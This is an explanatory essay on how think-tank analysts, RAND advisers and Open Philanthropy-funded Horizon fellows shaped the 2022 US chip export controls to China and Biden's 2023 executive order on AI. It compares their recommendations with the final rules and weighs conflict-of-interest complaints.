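The conflict-of-interest complaint concerns Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who was Open Philanthropy's main funder. In early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, a new AI company. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep Biden's chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had complained that appointments like Matheny's and Buchanan's let donors shape federal policy.

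Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethics rule, and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

In the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, Buchanan argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should stop worrying about who had the most data and concentrate on computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said the strongest technical evidence for this had come from a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used to train an AI model and how well the model performs. Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic wrote that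 paper while they worked elsewhere. Buchanan took an idea from them, but he can't have done so to protect Moskovitz's investment, which came afterwards.

That answers only part of the complaint. A donor who pays for a think tank helps decide which experts will be prominent when a new administration starts hiring, even if he never asks them for anything. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). That job gives him an interest in how people remember the policy, though it isn't evidence of why he acted as he did in 2021.

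Matheny had been Buchanan's boss at CSET and selected him knowing his views, much as Hitch had selected Enthoven. Whether Matheny, Buchanan and their colleagues then changed what the government did depends on the details of the rule.

### What the rule of October 2022 controlled

Before 2022, companies already needed a US licence to sell China certain chips and chipmaking tools, and officials decided case by case, historically approving most applications, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced a rule under which officials would by default refuse licences for the most advanced technology. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* describes the rule's targets as advanced chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors.

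The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a speed that matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Second, it had to score at least 4,800 for computing power. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992.

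Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could legally sell it there until October 2023, when the Commerce Department changed the limits to take account of a chip's computing power per unit of area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wished the government had used that measure from the start.

The second part required American companies to get a licence before supplying chipmaking equipment to factories in China that made advanced processors or memory chips. The third part barred "US persons", including citizens and green-card holders, from supporting such factories without permission, wherever the equipment came from. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that this third part attracted much of the early attention and that companies had to suspend some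 of their activities in China at once.

The controls also applied to chips made abroad, because the foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department claim authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. Taiwanese factories were therefore subject to the new limits, whether they made chips for Nvidia or for a Chinese designer. The ban covered all customers in China, even those with harmless commercial uses, according to *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

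### Khan's paper and the rule

In January 2021, the month Biden took office, CSET published its advice on chips in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). Khan wanted the United States and its allies to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips by denying it the tools to make its own, above all lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Immersion machines, the previous generation, use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. Khan wanted officials to refuse exports of both by default.

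By contrast, he wanted the allies to "broadly permit" exports of the chips themselves for peaceful commercial purposes. Once China had to import its chips, the allies could refuse particular buyers or uses, such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. The permitted sales mattered to the strategy because they gave China something to lose. The table compares Khan's advice with the rule.

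| The rule of October 2022 | Khan's advice, January 2021 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed refusal of tools for advanced chip factories | Presumed refusal of advanced tools, especially EUV and immersion lithography machines | Widely shared. Trump's officials had already worked to block EUV machines |
| Presumed refusal of advanced AI chips for every buyer in China | Broad permission for commercial sales, with controls on dangerous uses and users | Absent. Khan advised the opposite |
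| Authority over chips made abroad with American technology | Control of chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software, listed as an option | Widely shared. The government had done this to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 |
| Limits on supplying supercomputers | Controls on supercomputing organisations | Widely shared. The government had blacklisted some Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015 |
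| Restrictions on work by US persons | Not among the paper's summary recommendations | No clear match |
| American action first, agreement with allies later | Joint action with allies, and a warning against unilateral controls | Absent. Khan advised the opposite |

None of these provisions shows CSET's distinct influence. The rule agrees with Khan only where others had recommended or done much the same, and it went against him where it was boldest. Even on tools, the rule matches his recommendations only in part. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that the 2022 controls left a critical gap, because Chinese chipmakers kept acquiring immersion machines, which Khan had specifically named.

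Buchanan's argument about computing power comes closest to being a distinctive idea. Few people in Washington held it in 2021, and it gives a reason to restrict chips that Khan's paper lacked. If progress in AI depends on total computing power, then a harmless commercial data centre in China adds to the country's capacity just as a military one does. But Buchanan's article argued only that computing power mattered, and a government could accept that without banning chip sales to everyone in China.

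The chip ban apparently took shape inside the government. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes a plan that began with manufacturing equipment and later extended to AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China strategy (2026) adds that the NSC's technology staff informally consulted the leading AI companies and assumed that computing power and AI capability would rise together, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. Khan may have changed his mind, or his colleagues may have won the argument, but by 2025 he was defending strict limits on chips.

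When analysts work out a policy after joining the government, it is hard to credit their think tank's papers for it. It is easier to credit the analysts themselves, unless someone else was already asking for the policy.

### Huawei, SMIC and the Dutch machines

The first Trump administration had already treated Chinese chipmaking as a threat. In 2019 it put Huawei, the telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that cannot buy American technology without a licence. The measure did much less damage than officials had promised. Suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore used the foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

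The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines. In 2019 the Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep them out of China (CNAS 2025), two years before Khan recommended doing so. China has spent years trying to develop its own machines.

People who worked on the 2022 rule say it built on the Trump administration's work. McGuire told The Wire China that his colleagues had identified a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown the law allowed them to use it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that Trump's team had started the technology restrictions and his own had built them into a full strategy. Some staff also served under both presidents, including Thomas Krueger, who advised on export controls at the NSC from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's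 *Thomas Krueger*.

A Biden administration without anyone from CSET would therefore very probably have kept restricting Chinese chipmaking. But Trump's officials had mostly targeted companies one at a time. In *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, Swanson (2022) reported that observers considered their approach aggressive but scattershot, while the new rules affected dozens of firms and seemed to set a comprehensive policy. The first Trump administration did nothing like banning the sale of a whole class of chips to an entire country because of what they could contribute to AI.

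A weakness of this comparison is that any official in 2019 had less reason to care about AI chips than later officials did. Trump left office in January 2021, only eight months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that persuaded Buchanan and others that large investments in computing power would pay off.

The commission on AI is a less independent alternative to CSET than it seems. Its 2021 report to Congress also recommended export controls, and Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. But Matheny led CSET and sat on the commission, so the two may not have reached the same conclusion separately. Still, Sullivan could have found people with these views in more than one place. If Khan had stayed at Georgetown, McGuire might have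 done much of the work that Khan did after leaving.

Events explain even less of the rule's content. The Netherlands and Japan could see the same Chinese military build-up and the same progress in AI, but they did not propose to cut China off. American officials negotiated with them for months without an agreement, then went ahead alone. Under pressure, both governments agreed in January 2023 to follow, but they never went as far as Washington wanted. Perhaps they were reluctant mainly because their companies had a lot of business to lose, though so did American toolmakers.

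### Sullivan, the Treasury and the Commerce Department

Sullivan is a much more serious rival for the credit. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* he said that he had expected the intersection of technology and national security to be defining, and that he had created the NSC's technology directorate "from whole cloth". He made himself responsible for keeping up with its work, including the chip controls. According to The Wire China, the analysts were told during Biden's transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. So the White House wanted controls on equipment first and then hired people who knew how to design them.

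The evidence on AI chips is more favourable to the analysts. Buchanan described a small group who arrived with convictions about computing power that they could not yet prove. He said that Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard them out while the rest of the government was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He told ChinaTalk that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope", which suggests that Sullivan let them pursue an idea that had not been his.

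Sullivan's stated goal had changed by 16 September 2022, when he said in a speech that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." The reasoning was similar to the analysts'. If China can link enough older chips together, it can match the computing power of newer ones, so a fixed lead in the quality of each chip does not guarantee a lead in AI.

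The analysts moved quickly at first. The NSC's senior members approved an internal technology strategy by the summer of 2021, and an initial plan for the controls was ready late that year. Issuing the rule then took most of 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies agreed that the country needed some controls, but the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department disagreed with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office about how far to go.

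Treasury officials thought China would catch up regardless. Until then, they preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, because dependence would give the United States leverage in negotiations, while a ban would encourage Beijing to build its own industry. Their position on commercial chip sales was close to the one Khan had published in a CSET paper in January 2021, and closer than any other department's. The Treasury was on the losing side, and officials who had come from CSET helped defeat its position.

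Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared some of the Treasury's doubts, although her department issued the rule. In 2023, when officials were tightening the limits, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800. The White House and the other three agencies with a say refused. Late in 2024 Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", but she had also pressed the Dutch and Japanese hard to match the American restrictions. She seems to have disagreed more about which chips to restrict than about whether to restrict any.

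If these two departments had prevailed, Chinese companies would probably have kept buying chips like the A100. They lost because Biden sided with the NSC. He had told his staff to keep the controls narrow, using metaphors such as a scalpel, but on economic and technological competition with China more broadly, he told them to "go for the jugular." Given that attitude, he might well have approved a chip ban from other advisers, but only if they had proposed one.

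The split between departments is also poor evidence that CSET's alumni made the difference. The alumni worked on the side that wanted strict controls, but so did Pentagon officials worried about the Chinese military. Security departments generally favoured restriction and economic departments generally resisted it, as one would expect even if nobody from CSET had been involved.

Other officials remember Chhabra's organising. He had to win the support of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, and several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the policy. A former Commerce official said that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that the team had stretched the existing law as far as it would go. This is the most direct testimony for influence through people, and it comes from a department that often took the opposing side. Ambrose,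 writing ten days after the rule came out, called Sullivan the architect.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the recollections, many of them anonymous, of people who were proud of the policy. No public drafts show who first wrote the chip ban or who tried to remove it, so this case has nothing like the dated papers on the nuclear war plan.

The controls were popular in Congress too, where Republicans wanted stricter ones. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review in 2023 accusing the Commerce Department's export bureau of too often putting companies' interests before national security. This support made the rule easy to keep and tighten. But most of it came after the announcement, and officials had developed the details in relative secrecy, so the decision to cover AI chips probably did not come from Congress.

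The analysts probably had the most influence on timing. The rule came out less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a concern for governments around the world. Many officials could have seen a reason to restrict AI chips after that, but few would have in the summer of 2022. If the administration had waited, China could have spent the intervening months buying Nvidia's new and much more powerful H100, and the administration was anxious to act before that happened. In August China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with military exercises, which officials said made it easier to go ahead with a plan that had existed since late 2021.

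### After the analysts left

Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule, and became RAND's president that July. Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan were still in government, and the administration kept extending the controls while they were there. In October 2023 it banned exports of the A800 and the similar H800 to China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them busy. Buchanan thought both steps should have come sooner.

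Officials feared that China was getting American chips through other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published his administration's last major measure, the "AI diffusion" rule, which covered sales of AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy at all, and most of the world faced caps on how much computing power it could import. One former official compared the general approach to a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers.

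Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had worked on the rule and shared its aim, also saw a difficulty. He explained that selling more chips abroad raises the risk that some will reach China, while selling fewer leaves a market that Chinese companies might fill. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, thought the rule prevented legitimate sales to friendly countries. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

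The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which conflates two rules. The administration withdrew the diffusion rule, which Biden officials had hurried out in their final days in office. The controls of October 2022, which grew out of a long debate between departments that began in 2021, formally stayed in force, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 did not call for removing them.

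The 2022 policy also weakened in practice, as the Trump administration began trading chip controls for concessions. It first banned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within Biden's limits, and then in August 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. That May it had restricted exports of chip-design software after China held back rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and in July it lifted the restriction when Beijing resumed some sales. Sullivan had expected Trump to keep tightening the controls and was surprised when he didn't.

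One explanation is the loss of staff. Trump dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology, David Feith, in April 2025 and later closed the directorate that Sullivan had created. The Commerce Department's export bureau lost at least 30% of its staff working on export-control policy and licences. A former official told The Wire China to imagine "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Another explanation is that Trump wanted a trade deal and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could speak to him directly. Former officials from Trump's first term wrote to the commerce secretary to protest against one loosening of the controls, but Trump went ahead (Phenomenal World, 2025). The staff of a full technology directorate might have argued with him, but he had already dismissed Feith, whom he had appointed only months earlier.

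In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. By then China's government was less willing than Trump to allow the sales. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese officials were telling AI developers to run their models on Chinese chips, and that the officials were considering allowing the H200 for advanced research but had not yet approved any imports. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast for the next quarter.

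The controls on chipmaking tools have worked better. In June 2026 the American Enterprise Institute judged that the United States and its allies had denied China EUV machines, so Huawei could make only a fraction of what the American-led industry produces. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to preserve the American advantage, including the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

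By 2026, the United States refused China the most advanced tools but allowed it some commercial chips. This was broadly closer to what Khan had recommended in January 2021 than to the rule he later helped design, though he had nothing to do with the change. When Trump suggested in 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's newest chip, Khan objected that Chinese companies could compensate by buying more of them, and that unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the chip controls.

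## RAND, the Horizon fellows and the 2023 executive order on AI

CSET's alumni worked on the chip controls from inside the government. In 2022 and 2023 CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy, also supported two other ways for experts to influence AI policy. It gave RAND millions of dollars to spend at Jason Matheny's discretion, and RAND's researchers advised the White House from outside. It also started a fellowship that pays technical specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, now runs it.

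Critics saw both RAND and the Horizon fellowships as ways for a billionaire to influence AI rules. RAND's case mostly concerns one document, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Horizon's fellows have worked in dozens of offices, usually on texts issued under someone else's name.

### What the order made companies report

Section 4 of the order dealt with safety and security. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covers "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable AI models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Examples include models that help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such a model or showed an intent to. It relied on the Defense Production Act,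 a law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

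Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The duties also covered any computing cluster that sat in one data centre, had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

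At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the cluster threshold would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below that speed. At a third of it, the same training run would take about five weeks.

The order let the government find out what AI companies were doing, but did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. This was much less than some of RAND's people had asked for.

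### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's advisers knew the offices they were advising. Jeff Alstott had managed research on AI, biosecurity and other subjects at the intelligence agencies' research arm, which Matheny had once run. He then worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House, as an assistant director in the science office and a director for technology and national security at the NSC. By September 2023 he was a senior information scientist at RAND, and his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, lists these posts (Alstott, 2023).

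Matheny claimed some credit for the order before it came out. At an internal meeting in October 2023, he said RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Politico published a fuller account that December. Senator Ted Cruz summarised it in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

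Both descriptions could be accurate, since a long draft can still be only a first recommendation. Only the drafts could show how much of RAND's wording reached the final text. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. He also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft it, but in the remark the Examiner quotes, Matheny said only that RAND's analyses informed it.

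### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz says in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott gave the Senate on 19 September 2023. The table sets those recommendations beside section 4 of the order so that readers can check this claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Require operators of large clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, to report them, secure them and identify customers running very large computations | Owners must report clusters above 10^20 operations a second. Commerce must propose rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. No security standard | Partial |
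| Require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold must report how they protect their models. No minimum standard | Partial, with the same number |
| Require independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with the possibility of holding back unsafe models | Developers must report red-team results. No independent assessor and no power to hold back a model | Mostly absent |
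| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No safe harbour. A new advisory board may recommend ways to improve security and incident response in critical infrastructure | Absent |
| Require sellers of synthetic genes and synthesis machines to know their customers | The White House science office must write a framework that encourages customer screening. Agencies that fund life-science research must make their grantees buy from firms that follow it | Partial |
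| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequence screening, with no length threshold | Partial |

Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as stated. Four recommendations appear in the order in a weaker form, one is only faintly reflected, and one is missing. But the subject matter overlaps considerably. Alstott and the order both dealt with large computing clusters, stolen model weights and mail-order DNA, which is an unusual combination.

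The order may have been weaker for legal reasons. A president can demand information under the Defense Production Act, but a licensing system for AI would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Alstott was speaking to senators, who could legislate. The White House may have used everything from RAND that it thought it lawfully could.

The order's definition of a large cluster does not look like Alstott's, which was based on the number of chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's A100s, at their rated 624 trillion operations a second, could perform about 6 × 10^18 operations a second, a sixteenth of the order's threshold. Ten thousand of the faster H100s would also fall short. The order combined computing power with the speed of data transfer, as the chip rule of October 2022 had done, so officials who had worked on that rule are at least as likely as Alstott to be the source of the definition.

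Section 4 also contains much that Alstott's testimony does not mention, including the labelling of AI-generated images, a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and a separate memorandum on AI in national security.

### Earlier sources of the same ideas

Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order, while officials were still drafting it. If RAND was already sending the White House drafts, he may have been repeating to the Senate what he had told his former colleagues in private. Or he may have heard what the White House was planning and endorsed it. The testimony therefore can't show whether RAND gave the White House the 10^26 figure or got it from them.

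RAND's earlier records are better evidence. In March 2023 Matheny warned another Senate hearing, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, that the companies driving AI frequently operated outside the government's national security frameworks. On 19 April Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, with a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

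Politico disclosed the email in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott had told the recipients that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said it was not yet final. Matheny also recommended licensing, to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. RAND's people had thus promoted licensing more clearly than any other policy before the order, but the order did not include it.

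Other people had proposed much of the rest. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. These voluntary promises covered the substance of three of Alstott's recommendations. In the same month a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at AI companies, gave 10^26 operations as an example of where a government might set a threshold. That threshold, the order's closest match with Alstott's testimony, was therefore in print two months before he testified. Gene-synthesis screening was an even older idea, and the order told officials to build on existing government guidance.

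Compulsory reporting of computing clusters is therefore the idea most likely to have come through RAND, but the White House did not depend on RAND for the thinking behind it. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired in 2021, had argued since 2020 that computing power was what mattered in AI. Officials with that view would have welcomed Alstott's help. RAND probably saved them time and supplied some of the wording, which is useful when an order must pass through many departments. Without RAND, the order would most likely still have contained some reporting duty.

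### Open Philanthropy's gifts and the Anthropic shares

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico. It gave another $10.5 million in October. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, Matheny divided this money among a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund. The total for the year was $26 million, more than the $16 million in Cruz's letter. The foundation's website lists three later gifts totalling $13.5 million, including $6 million from Open Philanthropy for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

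RAND said it had strict rules to stop funders influencing its findings and that the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. The dates partly support this. Matheny gave his Senate warning the month before the first gift, and Alstott was circulating a detailed, though not final, licensing proposal in the month it arrived. The October money came too late to have paid for much work on the order. Open Philanthropy seems to have picked people who already agreed with it, as McNamara and Matheny had done with their own appointments. The money lets them hire staff and answer a White House request quickly, which people with other views may lack the time or staff to do.

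The foundation's links to AI companies made the complaint more serious. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of its money, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. The month before the gift, Matheny, who decided how to spend it, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with power over who sits on the company's board. Open Philanthropy had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

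Cruz's letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of these AI companies, neither of which controls it. The foundation said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a financially disinterested trustee. Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any profit from his shares would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

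Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy disagreed about whether regulation would help leading AI companies such as Anthropic. Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench them because only some companies could cope with it. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. The order fits his description better. By Alstott's account, 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had used to train a model, so a start-up building something smaller did not have to report to the government. The lower threshold for biological models is a partial exception. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners", which is some evidence that Alstott and Matheny were not promoting licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

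### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon fellowship came out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who studied the AI workforce there and helped recruit staff, met many people who understood the technology but had no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that hiring them was risky and that he knew of very few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship, which Zwetsloot says he ran independently, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

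Applicants for the fellowship now submit short written answers and compete for junior, standard or senior places. The 2026 call for applications, reposted by Opportunity Desk (2026), introduced the senior grade for people with about twelve years' experience. They may advise senior decision-makers, so future fellows may have more authority than the early ones did.

Fellows receive about ten weeks of mostly online, part-time training in how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides agree. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and junior fellows earned $70,000. In 2026 it advertised pay from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay below private-sector levels partly to avoid attracting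 people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

The host directs and supervises the work. Horizon checks in occasionally to offer career advice and help the fellow find a permanent job.

Open Philanthropy's list of the first class, from 2022, has 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Five worked on biosecurity and ten on AI, including one at the Center for Democracy and Technology who worked on fairness in government technology.

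By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 fellows placed since 2022, with another 35 in its 2026 group. That July, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) told applicants they would join more than 100 other fellows and alumni. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives 150 "fellows placed", but the sentence it quotes from Horizon's 2025 review refers to everyone the institute's programmes had helped into technology policy.

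In its 2025 call for applicants, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy roles. In its 2026 notice, it said less precisely that a large majority stay in policy and public service. Neither statement separates government jobs from think-tank jobs or shows how many fellows would have gone into policy anyway, as people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably want to do. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, although every fellow interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

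Horizon has since added another route into policy work, a nine-month Career Accelerator. The program offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant, which can fund unpaid policy work or a move to Washington, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*.

### The critics and the host offices

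In October 2023 Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's effort to write AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI companies. These offices were good choices for anyone hoping to influence AI law, but they were also where a specialist would be most useful.

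Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent.

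Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, worried more about where Congress would focus. He expected it to act on AI once, if at all. If its advisers directed that effort at the risk of human extinction, Congress might never deal with the biased or inaccurate systems that people already used.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not direct fellows to particular offices, and does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. It also refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, but also that it would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The first class was therefore probably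 more worried about catastrophe than a random group of technologists. Horizon's description of the fellowship no longer includes the wording about catastrophic risks.

The Washington Examiner reported in 2025 that later fellows have varied views and that some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. The charity-data site Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, now President Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member.

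It is unclear how much Horizon still depends on its first patron. Other early donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's charities, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Cause IQ lists only $3.9 million in contributions to Horizon that year, so the larger figure may be a pledge over several years. The two largest gifts for 2024 listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, about $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through donor-advised funds. These funds can pass on money without revealing whose it was, which makes Skaggs's request for disclosure hard to satisfy.

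Some host offices said they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator "is the decider" and that senior aides always supervised the fellow. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's own priorities. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and Rounds's did not respond.

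Supervision is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives fellows orders, but it is less convincing as proof that the fellows have no influence, because a senator with no technical training may have nobody else who can tell whether a fellow's advice is sound. Selection is possible here too, since an office that already cares about AI risk can ask for a fellow who shares its concern.

Other fellowships raise the same questions. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to those run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and by TechCongress, which placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Under Stretton's rule, a donor interested in AI policy could not pay for a specialist to work on it in Congress. That would remove the conflict of interest, but unless Congress paid for more specialists itself, its members would depend more on company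 lobbyists for technical advice. Zwetsloot made much the same point, and said he hoped government would eventually employ enough experts to make fellowships like his unnecessary.

### Looking for a provision that a fellow wrote

No published reporting traces a provision of law or policy to a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy wrote in its description of the fellowship that fellows would help draft legislation, so some have probably written parts of bills. A fellow who did so for a senator would not normally sign the draft.

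The closest candidates involve chip exports. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department's export bureau. Both received offers to stay in government.

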